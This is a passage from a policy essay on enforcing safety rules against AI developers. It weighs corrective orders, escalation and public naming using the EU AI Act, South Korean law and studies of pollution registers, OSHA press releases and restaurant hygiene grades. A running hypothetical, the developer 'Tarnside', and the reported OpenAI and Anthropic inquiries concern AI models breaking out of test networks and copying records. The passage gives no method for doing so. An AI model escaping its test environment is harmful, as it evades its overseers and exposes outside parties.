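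Cooley notes that the ministry can go further and order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. But the fine for disobeying an order to stop is also capped at 30 million won, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that a foreign company that has paid such a fine may also have to appoint a representative in South Korea, but any large developer with many Korean users must do that anyway. Companies may well obey for other reasons, such as staying on good terms with the ministry, but a developer willing to lose that goodwill could pay the fine and leave the fault in place.

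## The case for starting with correction and escalating to publicity

An authority can also use the two tools in sequence, asking a company to fix the problem and publicly naming the company only if it doesn't. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed the theory behind this approach as an alternative to relying on punishment alone or cooperation alone. Under that theory, the authority starts with persuasion, becomes tougher if the company does not respond, and returns to cooperation once the company has fixed the problem.

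The theory's supporters draw these steps as a pyramid because they expect most cases to end at the wide bottom. *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes a version in which an authority first explains what a rule is for, then sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties, and finally brings criminal charges or revokes a licence. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, recommends trying the lower steps until they fail, partly because they are cheaper. He also argues that companies cooperate more readily at the bottom when they know the authority can move up. The theory also includes moving back down, and Valerie Braithwaite (2007) writes in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* that an authority should ease off once it gets cooperation.

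The sequence helps because an authority seldom knows at the start whether a company is willing to fix a fault. Punishing every company antagonises those that would have fixed the fault anyway, but the others can ignore an authority that only ever persuades. A first request takes little effort, and the authority can learn from the response whether the company is willing to act.

In Tarnside's case, the authority might begin by asking for a repair plan. If the plan doesn't arrive, it issues the order with the thirty-day and ninety-day deadlines. If Tarnside misses a deadline, the authority publishes its name and what it failed to do. Daily fines and a halt to testing could follow. When the outside engineer confirms that the networks are sealed, the authority publishes the confirmation and closes the case.

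Waiting makes the publicity fairer and more informative. The authority can say that Tarnside missed a deadline without first settling who was to blame for the break-in. Customers can also use the notice to distinguish Tarnside from its rivals. If four developers had the same fault and three repaired it, a bank would learn far more from the name of the fourth than from a list of all four.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has used a similar sequence with mobile apps since 2019. It tests apps for breaches such as collecting too much personal data and tells their developers to fix them. It then names the apps that miss the deadline, sets a further one, and can have app stores remove any that still do not comply. The ministry can repeat this with little effort because it deals with thousands of apps and can retest them from outside. An authority would need access to Tarnside's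 systems to retest its networks.

If the authority waits to publicize a problem, other companies learn about it later or never. The authority can avoid this by immediately publishing the technical lesson without naming the company.

### Condemning the act or branding the company

When an authority resorts to publicity, the tone may matter. In *Shame and Modernity*, Braithwaite (1993) argues that shaming is most effective when it is reintegrative, meaning that it condemns what an offender did but leaves a way back to good standing. He contrasts this with stigmatisation, which treats the offender as an outcast. On this theory, people who feel rejected are more likely to blame somebody else, become angry with the authority and defy it.

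A reintegrative notice about Tarnside would state that the company left a network open, call this unacceptable and set out what the company must do to close the case. A stigmatising notice would call Tarnside a reckless company that nobody should trust with powerful AI, a charge that it could not answer with any repair.

Makkai and Braithwaite (1994), in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, tested the theory on Australian nursing homes. They sorted inspection teams into three groups by the teams' views on how to treat homes that broke the rules. One group favoured reintegrative shaming, another favoured tolerance and understanding, and the third had a more stigmatising attitude. The researchers then looked at how each home's compliance changed after its inspection.

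Compliance improved significantly in homes visited by the reintegrative teams. It fell by about as much in homes visited by the stigmatising teams, and the change in homes visited by the tolerant teams was in between. The tolerant teams' weaker results suggest that starting with correction should still involve expressing disapproval, as the reintegrative teams did.

The study is only indirect evidence about publicity sanctions, however. It classified inspectors by their beliefs, which may have been correlated with other differences, such as the inspectors' skill or which homes they visited. More importantly, inspectors meet the people who run a nursing home face to face, whereas an authority can word a public notice carefully but can't control the press coverage that reaches a developer's managers alongside it.

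A later study, *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism* (Harris, 2007), surveyed 652 tax offenders about whether they had felt reintegrated or stigmatised during enforcement, and also reported results consistent with the theory's predictions. But these offenders were individuals. A large company has no feelings, so the theory applies to it only through the managers who decide how it responds.

An authority could still borrow two practical features by stating the conditions for closing the case in the notice itself and announcing the repair as prominently as the failure. Without that announcement, people who search for Tarnside in three years will find only the break-in.

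### Publishing every order

Another option is to publish each corrective order as soon as the authority issues it. American bank regulators generally kept their enforcement orders private until 1989, when Congress required them to make the orders public after a wave of savings-and-loan failures.

In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) compared the regulators' behaviour before and after their orders became public. Afterwards, regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on warning signs that the public could also see. The orders also became longer and more complex and contained more boilerplate.

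Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* explains that the 1989 law changed many other things about bank regulation, so publication may not account for the whole difference. But regulators intervened sooner and more often in counties with higher news circulation, which suggests they were responding at least partly to the prospect of people reading about their decisions.

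Publicity can put pressure on the authority as well as the company. Starting with private correction weakens that pressure, because outsiders can't tell whether the authority is patiently getting a fault repaired or letting a company off. An AI regulator could publish how many cases it has open and how long each has lasted, and name companies only when they fail to comply.

The bank study also gives reasons for caution. Boilerplate makes an order such as "improve safeguards" hard to enforce, so more orders do not necessarily mean more repairs. A regulator that relies on publicly visible warning signs may also pay less attention to faults that only an inspector can find, such as Tarnside's open test network.

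Publicizing an order is particularly dangerous for a bank because depositors who read about it may withdraw their money, which can weaken the bank before it has finished the repair. An AI developer has no depositors. Losing customers would not undo a repair such as closing a connection in a test network, but it could leave a small developer with less money to spend on safety.

### The EU's steps for general-purpose AI

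The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission formal powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers and holds informal talks with them about compliance. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice". The formal powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026, are for when talks are not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that lawmakers designed them to become increasingly severe.

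| Step | What the Commission can do | What this could mean for Tarnside |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss compliance informally | Officials ask how the connection came to be open |
| Information request | Demand documents by a deadline | Tarnside hands over the network's logs and its contract with the supplier |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code | Experts check whether the model ignores signs that its target is real |
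| Requested measures | Ask the developer to comply or reduce a risk, or make its own commitments binding | Tarnside has an outsider check every test network |
| Market limits | Ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Tarnside keeps the new model off the EU market |

The measures the Commission can request under *Article 93* work much like corrective orders, because it can fine a developer that does not carry them out. A commitment the Commission has made binding resembles a consent order. The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allow the Commission to reopen the case if the developer breaks the commitment.

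The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. South Korea's maximum fine for ignoring an order, about $21,000, is trivial by comparison.

The Commission can fine a developer for withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. It can also fine a developer for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act itself, so it does not have to take every other step first. But it must share its preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond.

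The repair step has a gap that could matter in a case like Tarnside's. Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures that reduce a serious risk if an evaluation of the model has raised a substantiated concern. Read literally, the article may require officials to evaluate a model before they can request them. But Tarnside's model could behave just as its developer expected in an evaluation while its test networks remained open. The procedural rules help a little by letting the Commission ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts a model and for every level of access that employees have.

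Publicly naming the company is not one of the formal steps, and the Act emphasises confidentiality. Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, source code and the conduct of investigations, and Recital 167 gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" among authorities as a reason. The procedural rules do not require the Commission to publish its decisions.

A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can use trade secrecy to obstruct scrutiny under Article 78. It proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. This would help an authority diagnose a fault, but it wouldn't help customers or rival developers learn about it.

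The Commission can still speak publicly to some extent. Article 78 preserves its right to issue warnings, and the procedural rules let it disclose information that a company considers confidential if an overriding interest justifies disclosure. A missed deadline is also unlikely to be a trade secret. Christoph notes that the Commission published preliminary findings against online platforms under the Digital Services Act. He thinks its early cases made platforms take their duties more seriously, even though none led to a fine in the first year.

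### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, an official said in remarks carried by Euronext. The following month, the Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies around the world, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

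OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the AI Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One of the questions was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

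On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened any. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the break-ins affected any organisations in the EU.

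So far the Commission has roughly followed the sequence that responsive regulation recommends, moving to formal requests when voluntary cooperation fell short. But the publicity came before any default. The companies had announced the incidents themselves, and journalists reported the planned proceedings before the Commission had confirmed any. With companies this prominent, an authority can decide when to publish its own verdict, but it can't reserve publicity for a later stage of enforcement because the case is already widely known.

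### Will the authority come back?

Escalation gives a company a reason to act only if the company expects the authority to return and check. Suppose Tarnside can save $2 million by ignoring a request for repairs, but would face a $20 million penalty if the authority found out. With a 5 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $1 million, so ignoring the request is cheaper. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected penalty rises to $4 million, making the repairs the cheaper choice.

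In this calculation, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size, but managers may not think this way. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed the chief executives of 410 nursing homes and compared their answers with official compliance records. They found partial support for the view that homes comply better when the executive thinks the authority is likely to detect a breach. Neither the expected likelihood of punishment nor its expected severity predicted compliance. A companion paper, *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994), also found partial support for the effect of detection, using data on homes over time.

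These results are some evidence against the claim that a severe final sanction makes persuasion work, but they don't refute it. Nursing home regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions, none comparable to a fine of several billion euros. Still, the results suggest that an AI authority with a limited budget should fund inspections before it seeks larger fines.

The AI Office has few frontier developers to keep in touch with, but its staff is also small. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If those 40 did nothing but follow the 30 or so companies that received information requests, there would be little more than one employee per company. Christoph cites a recommendation to expand the staff supervising general-purpose AI to at least 160 by 2030.

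The Commission has promised to place more trust in developers that signed its voluntary code of practice and to send more information requests to those that did not, such as Meta. This saves effort, but it rewards companies for a promise. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the code, and both had break-ins. A developer's record of completing repairs would better show how closely the AI Office needs to watch it.

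### Will it use the severest step?

According to *Responsive regulation in practice*, the softer steps succeed only if the authority is able and willing to impose a severe sanction. Before August 2026, the Commission could not impose one. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. The Commission can now fine a developer for refusing to allow an evaluation.

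European officials' willingness to use these penalties is less certain. The Next Web also reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. If officials expected the same response to a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic, they might hesitate, and the companies would have reason to doubt that they would be fined. Recalling a model would also hurt European businesses that had built products on it, as well as the developer.

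A good argument for placing publicity between an order and the severest sanctions is that the threat of it is easier to believe than a threat of recall. An authority can announce that a company has missed a deadline with little harm to itself or the company's customers. The threat is weak, though, if the company has already had months of bad press over the original incident.

### First failures

Responsive regulation is more useful after a failure than before one. If the first failure leads only to a request for repairs, companies may have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose thorough checks would cost Tarnside $500,000 a year. Without them, it has a 10 per cent chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $2 million in repairs and nothing else. That is an expected cost of $200,000 a year, so managers who consider only the company's money, and not the harm to the people whose records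 the model copied, would skip the checks.

An authority can deal with this by making its first step depend on how careless the company was. If Tarnside had ignored its own engineers' warnings, the authority could immediately fine it or issue a public notice, then order repairs. Tarnside could still regain its standing by doing the work. But carelessness is harder to judge than a missed deadline, so the authority would lose some of the speed and certainty of naming companies only when they default.

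Some first failures are too dangerous for gradual escalation. Suppose a developer is still running a model that has a 2 per cent chance each month of causing $10 billion of damage. Over three months of persuasion, the expected damage would be almost $600 million, however cooperative the company was. In such cases, the authority should order the developer to stop running the model first and work out the cause afterwards.

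EU law lets the Commission act in such emergencies even before it opens proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. But it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has infringed the Act, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers failures during research. Keeping a model off the market also would not stop a break-in from a test network, because developers run those tests before release. An order to suspend the tests would address the danger directly.

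In an emergency the authority may also have to publish the company's name at once, so that possible victims can check their systems.

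## Does publicity make firms safer? Pollution registers and workplace press releases

Much of the evidence on how companies respond to publicity comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial pollution in the United States. Since 1987, manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release if they make or use more than a set amount of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the reports in a database. The list of chemicals grew from more than 300 to more than 600 by 1995. The register does not limit how much a plant may release.

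This is a routine disclosure duty rather than a publicity sanction, but it tests the assumption behind naming companies, that outsiders who learn how a company performs will push it to do better. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, notes that reported releases fell by more than 45 per cent between 1988 and 1994, and that the EPA counted the programme among the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the publicity.

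### Share prices and later emissions

The EPA released plants' pollution figures to the public in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the figures were news to both journalists and investors. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and shares in companies on the register did worse on the day of the release than the overall market's movement would have predicted.

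Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that companies later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry if their shares had fallen most when the figures came out. This fits what supporters of publicity hope will happen: investors learn about the pollution and sell, and managers clean up to win them back.

However, the companies whose shares fell furthest were presumably those with surprisingly bad figures, and some of them would probably have improved the next year anyway. Bui found another problem with the share-price evidence. The usual statistical test treats each company's fall as a separate piece of evidence, but the EPA released every company's figures at the same time. If the oil price happened to drop that day, fifty oil companies would lose value together and the test would count one coincidence fifty times. When Bui corrected for this, the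 fall in petroleum companies' shares was no longer statistically significant.

Bui and a colleague had earlier found no significant response in Massachusetts house prices to the releases that nearby plants reported, even though people who live near a plant have a more direct interest in its pollution than investors do.

### Ordinary regulation as a rival explanation

Nobody tracked toxic releases across the United States before 1987, so researchers cannot compare plants before and after the register began. Bui instead asked what besides the register could have made oil refineries cleaner. Refineries had reported some of the largest reductions, and they cannot easily replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one.

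Bui found that refineries had become much cleaner, and that they had not done it by changing their inputs or products. But their toxic air emissions closely followed their emissions of ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur oxides and fine particles, which the government does limit. Toxic pollution was lower at refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary pollutants, and it also depended on how strictly regulators treated those pollutants in the area. She concluded that much of the improvement was a by-product of conventional regulation, and that people had credited the register with some of what ordinary rules had achieved.

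Bui still thought the register had probably helped. Refineries released smaller amounts of toxic pollution relative to their output in states with the strictest additional rules on toxic chemicals, such as statewide reduction targets. She thought the register most likely worked by giving state and local governments figures they could use to tighten their rules. Fisse similarly argued that official publicity should prompt governments to intervene. If Bui is right, publicity made plants cleaner partly by leading to binding rules, so the register's record is weak support for using publicity instead of such rules. But she studied a single, heavily regulated industry, and states with strict rules may have differed in other ways. Her results are a good reason not to credit the register with the whole fall in pollution, but they don't show how much of it the register caused.

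Releases may also have fallen less than plants reported. Plants supply the figures themselves, and Bui notes that they had no uniform standard and that the public could not check the results. Government quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Some plants reported a total smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from the EPA's own monitors. The monitors did not always show drops as large as those the plants reported.

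An authority that judged AI developers by their own incident counts would have the same problem, with fewer outside readings to check them against.

### Which plants improved

Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011), in *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, followed thousands of plants after the EPA added chemicals to its pollution register. Plants close to their company's headquarters improved more than distant ones. The researchers had predicted this because senior managers belong to the community around the headquarters and so feel its disapproval more strongly, and because they can more easily send experts to a plant nearby.

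Plants owned by private companies also improved more than those owned by publicly traded ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that falling share prices drive the clean-up, because a private company has no public share price to protect. The draft's abstract reports that smaller plants improved faster, but its introduction reports that larger ones did.

The result about distance could matter for AI. A frontier developer's senior managers may work in the same building as the engineers who run its tests, so a notice about the tests would reach people with the power to change them. If a contractor builds the test networks, the people who would have to make the changes are further from those managers.

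### Emissions that moved out of view

A company can also respond to publicity by moving the problem somewhere the public doesn't look. The clearest evidence comes from the EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which started in 2010 and generally covers facilities that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. These facilities must report their emissions, which the EPA publishes on an interactive map, but they don't have to reduce them.

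*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) studied American power plants between 2004 and 2018. Power plants made a good test because the government already had emissions data from before the programme began, for plants both above and below the threshold. These data were public but hard to find and use, so the study measures the effect of the EPA making existing information prominent. Plants in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by about 7 per cent relative to plants outside it.

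But some companies owned both reporting and exempt plants. At their exempt plants, emission rates rose by 25 per cent in one version of the analysis and 56 per cent in another, compared with plants whose owners had nothing to report. *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller, 2024) gives the range as 25 to 60 per cent. When Yang and colleagues looked at all of a company's plants together, they no longer found a reduction.

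Suppose a company's reporting plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year and its exempt plant emits 20,000. A 7 per cent cut at the first removes 7,000 tonnes, and a 35 per cent rise at the second adds 7,000. The public map shows the company getting cleaner, but its total emissions are unchanged.

The size of this shift is uncertain because the 25 per cent figure was only weakly significant. The result for whole companies is also imprecise, because nearly all the companies in the sample owned at least one reporting plant, which left few others for comparison. The data can't rule out a small overall reduction. Natural gas also became cheap during these years, which gave coal plants a reason to switch fuel even without publicity.

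The shift could also have exaggerated the main result, because emissions that companies moved to exempt plants would make reporting plants look better by comparison. Yang and colleagues checked this by removing exempt plants whose owners also had reporting plants. The estimated cut at reporting plants was still 6.4 per cent.

Other studies of greenhouse-gas disclosure found cuts of similar size. Tomar's *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* estimates that industrial facilities in the American programme reduced their emissions by 7.9 per cent after the EPA published the data. It attributes the cut mainly to facilities comparing themselves with their peers and worrying about future legislation. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, by Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, found that British listed companies cut emissions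 by about 8 per cent relative to other European companies after a disclosure law took effect in 2013. The British law applied to whole companies rather than to individual plants above a threshold, so companies had less reason to move emissions between their plants.

These studies do not settle who put pressure on the companies. Yang and colleagues found that plants with publicly traded owners made cuts of about 10 per cent, compared with 6 per cent at other plants, and took this as a sign of shareholder pressure. Doshi and colleagues found the opposite pattern for toxic chemicals.

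AI laws often have thresholds too. If an authority published incidents only for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, Tarnside could run its riskiest tests on a slightly smaller model. If the authority published only incidents in a developer's own networks, Tarnside could shift more testing to contractors. Either way, its public record would improve while the danger to outsiders stayed the same or grew. Muller recommends that disclosure rules cover as much as possible, which for AI would mean including small models, internal tests and contractors.

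Publicity also lasts only as long as the government chooses to continue it. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to permanently end greenhouse-gas reporting for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). In February 2026 it postponed the deadline for the latest reports from March to October. It expected to finalize the proposal by then, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). A company that expects a register to close has less reason to spend money on looking good in it.

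### Notices that arrive in the post

People have to look up pollution registers themselves, but a 1996 American law required water suppliers to send their customers an annual report on contaminants in the water and any violations of drinking-water rules. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report directly to customers, reduced their violations by an estimated 30 to 44 per cent as a result.

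This fits Brandeis's condition that the facts must reach the people they concern. Publicity also appears to have worked here even though most households can't switch to another tap water supplier. Customers could still complain to the supplier or to local politicians, and managers may have wanted to avoid reporting a violation to everyone they served. A bank that could not easily replace Tarnside might likewise complain instead of leaving.

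But customers drink the water, whereas a break-in from a test network mostly harms people other than the developer's users. A notice emailed to every user would probably get less reaction than one about contaminated water, unless users worried about their own data.

### OSHA's press releases

The studies above concern disclosure by whole industries, whereas OSHA's press releases publicly sanctioned individual employers. Johnson explains that the agency sent them to local newspapers and trade publications, with a cutoff of $40,000 in fines in some regions and $45,000 in others. Only about 1 per cent of inspections led to fines that large. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers were unlikely to know how large a fine would lead to a press release.

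Johnson compared cases with fines just above and just below the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine. He examined what inspectors found over the next three years at the fined workplace's "peers", meaning other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km.

The regional offices did not follow the rule closely. Some large fines led to no press release, and some smaller ones did. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a release by only 24 percentage points. Johnson found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection among the peers of workplaces just above the cutoff than among the peers of those just below. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the effect of one press release:

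0.40 fewer violations ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations at peers of workplaces below the cutoff, so this is a fall of 73 per cent. The division also magnifies the uncertainty, and the published margin of error includes reductions from about 0.4 violations to more than the average of 2.3. The study is therefore good evidence that the releases reduced violations, but the true effect could be far from 73 per cent.

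Several checks support Johnson's interpretation. He found no effect when he replaced the real cutoff with arbitrary ones. Two OSHA regions had used the $40,000 cutoff for years before 2009, and during those years peers improved in those regions but not in others. In a 2017 draft of the study, Johnson also found 47 per cent fewer inspections after very serious accidents, such as deaths, among the peers of workplaces just above the cutoff. This suggests that employers made workplaces safer rather than just tidying up before an inspection.

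The effect was smaller at greater distances. Among all peers within 50 km, a release led to about 0.7 fewer violations per inspection. It had no effect on workplaces in other sectors, even nearby ones.

Peers also fixed faults that the press release had not mentioned. Their violations of the rules it mentioned and their other violations fell by the same number, though the fall was proportionally larger for the rules it mentioned. A notice about Tarnside's open connection might therefore lead rivals to check their safety more generally, but a regulator could not rely on it to get every rival to fix that particular fault.

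Johnson also found that violations OSHA classed as wilful or repeat fell among peers. OSHA calls a violation "repeat" if it has already cited the employer for the same hazard, so this is the closest any study here comes to measuring repeat failures. But the measure also includes wilful violations, and it covers the named workplace's neighbours rather than the workplace itself.

The improvement among peers seems to have lasted for the three years Johnson studied, although Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, told Safety+Health that he doubted a release about one large fine would have a lasting effect. Foulke also complained that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small fine would get no press release, and the study doesn't address this objection. An AI authority that publicised only dramatic break-ins could similarly overlook a developer with many small failures, even if these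 were a better sign of poor safety.

### What the 210 inspections mean

Johnson equated one press release with 210 inspections in the published study, but with 40 or more in the 2017 draft. He based the draft figure on about 20 peers within 5 km, and estimated that a release improved each one two to three times as much as an inspection would have. He said this was probably an underestimate because it left out workplaces further away. In slides from 2022, he reported that a release led peers within 50 km to improve 75 per cent as much as if OSHA had inspected each of them.

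One press release can have the same effect as 210 inspections only because it reaches so many employers, so the comparison depends heavily on how many peers a firm has.

### The employer that OSHA named

The evidence on the named employers themselves is much weaker. In Johnson's study, inspectors later found an average of 2.5 violations per inspection at workplaces just below the cutoff and 1.4 fewer at those just above it. But the comparison included inspections that followed a complaint, a referral or an accident. Publicity could change how often people complain, and therefore which workplaces OSHA inspects and what it finds there. When Johnson left those inspections out, the difference fell to 0.64 and was not statistically significant.

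The larger estimate is also hard to believe. If crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by about 24 percentage points here too, each release would have prevented nearly six violations per inspection (1.4 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 5.8) at workplaces that averaged only 2.5. The true effect is probably much smaller. This part of the study covered only a few hundred inspections, and Johnson called the results "suggestive" in the draft.

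The effect on the named employer may be smaller, partly because it had already been inspected and heavily fined, either of which could lead to improvements. Employers just below the cutoff had been too, so Johnson's study shows what publicity adds to an inspection and a large fine. It can't show what naming would achieve without either, as under Japan's AI law.

### Where unions were weak

The effect of the press releases varied with unionisation. Johnson found that a release led to about 1.8 fewer violations per inspection among peers within 10 km in areas where more of the inspected workplaces had a union, but the estimated effect was almost zero in areas where fewer did. He found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers avoid paying union fees.

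This fits Johnson's suggestion that workers use publicity when they have the power to. Strong unions in an area seemed to help even at workplaces without a union. But the areas may have differed in ways unrelated to unions. The estimate of zero is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to about one violation per inspection.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

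The evidence that publicity deters other firms is considerably stronger than the evidence that it deters the firm named. Johnson has good evidence that naming one employer made others safer, at least where unions were strong. None of these studies shows convincingly that naming a company prevents that company from repeating the failure. An authority would therefore have some reason to expect a published notice about Tarnside to make its rivals check their networks, but much less reason to expect it to make Tarnside fix its own.

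How much of the general effect would carry over to AI depends on what produced it in other industries.

| What the effect seems to have depended on | Frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Similar companies see the publicity | Yes. They follow one another closely, and some share a contractor |
| The publicity alerts them to a risk they had overlooked | Partly. They may not know about the fault, but they already expect reporters to cover serious failures |
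| Workers can put pressure on managers | Possibly. Engineers can move to a rival, but Johnson measured the strength of unions |
| The company can't move the problem out of view | Not if the rules leave out smaller models, research or contractors |
| Someone other than the company measures the result | Seldom. Most incident figures come from the developers |

The second row of the table may matter most. OSHA's policy was new to most regions and the agency had not announced it, so local employers could learn for the first time from a press release that their own violations might end up in the newspaper. Frontier developers have known for years that theirs might, so a notice about Tarnside would add little to their general fear of publicity.

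Johnson has pointed out that employees at companies such as Google use social media to publicise their employers' bad practices. AI engineers could do the same without a union, although no study here tests whether that has a similar effect on safety.

Publicity also has less of an advantage over inspection when there are few companies. Suppose a notice about Tarnside led each of five rivals to improve 75 per cent as much as an inspection would. The notice would then achieve as much as about four inspections (5 × 0.75 = 3.75), rather than 210. An authority that had the budget to inspect all five would get more improvement by doing so, and would also learn whether their test networks were sealed.

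## Do public grades measure safety? Restaurant hygiene scores

An authority can also condense its inspectors' findings into a grade that anybody can read at a glance. The best-known example is in Los Angeles County, which had inspected restaurants for years without making them show customers the results. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show unsanitary restaurant kitchens, and a month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display hygiene grades. From January 1998, a restaurant that scored at least 90 out of 100 received an A card for its window, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Below 70, the card showed the numerical score.

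Unlike OSHA's press releases, the cards covered good performers as well as bad ones. Customers also saw them while choosing where to eat, which is about as close as publicity can come to meeting Brandeis's condition.

### Scores, customers and hospital admissions

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or about 5 per cent, where display was mandatory. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its score. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C. The paper also found that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 per cent relative to the rest of California.

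The third finding, on hospital admissions, was the most important because it was the only one that measured harm. Scores can rise because inspectors become more lenient, and customers can respond to a grade that has little to do with hygiene.

The finding was very influential. *Full Disclosure*, the book on targeted transparency, treated restaurant grades as a model for other policies. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) examined the debates that preceded such decisions and found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of them.

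### An outbreak that peaked before the grades

Ho and his colleagues began re-examining the result while designing a randomised trial of grading for Seattle and the surrounding King County. They planned to count hospital admissions, but these varied so much by chance that the trial would have struggled to detect even a 20 per cent fall. To understand why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the original hospital data, which covered 1995 to 1999, to cover 1983 to 2009. They also collected reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous than admissions.

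The longer record showed that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994 and appeared to come mainly from a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and infections fell for years afterwards. Northern California had no such outbreak, so infections there did not fall in the same way. The original data began just after the peak, so the later part of the decline in Los Angeles looked like a response to the grades.

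Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants. These are the reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people:

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In the first year of grading, cases fell by 20 per cent in Los Angeles and by 41 per cent in Orange County.

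Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which repeats a calculation on places that did not receive the treatment. Any effect that appears there must come from something else. They applied Jin and Leslie's formula to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998. None of those counties had changed its policy, and San Diego and Riverside had already been grading restaurants for decades. The formula gave an apparent fall in admissions of roughly a quarter, about the same as for Los Angeles.

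### The missing term

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant grades should not affect. Another problem was that their formula allowed the two kinds of illness to follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed that they followed the same trend in the rest of the state. Adding an interaction term to the formula would have let the trends differ there too.

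An invented example shows how this can create an effect out of nothing. Suppose that grades do not work, and that in both regions foodborne illness falls by 20 per cent while other digestive disorders rise by 10 per cent. Outside Los Angeles, the formula replaces the two trends with their average, a fall of 5 per cent. Los Angeles then seems to have done 15 points better than expected on foodborne illness and 15 points worse on everything else:

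without the term: (−20 − (−5)) − (10 − (−5)) = −30

with the term: (−20 − (−20)) − (10 − 10) = 0

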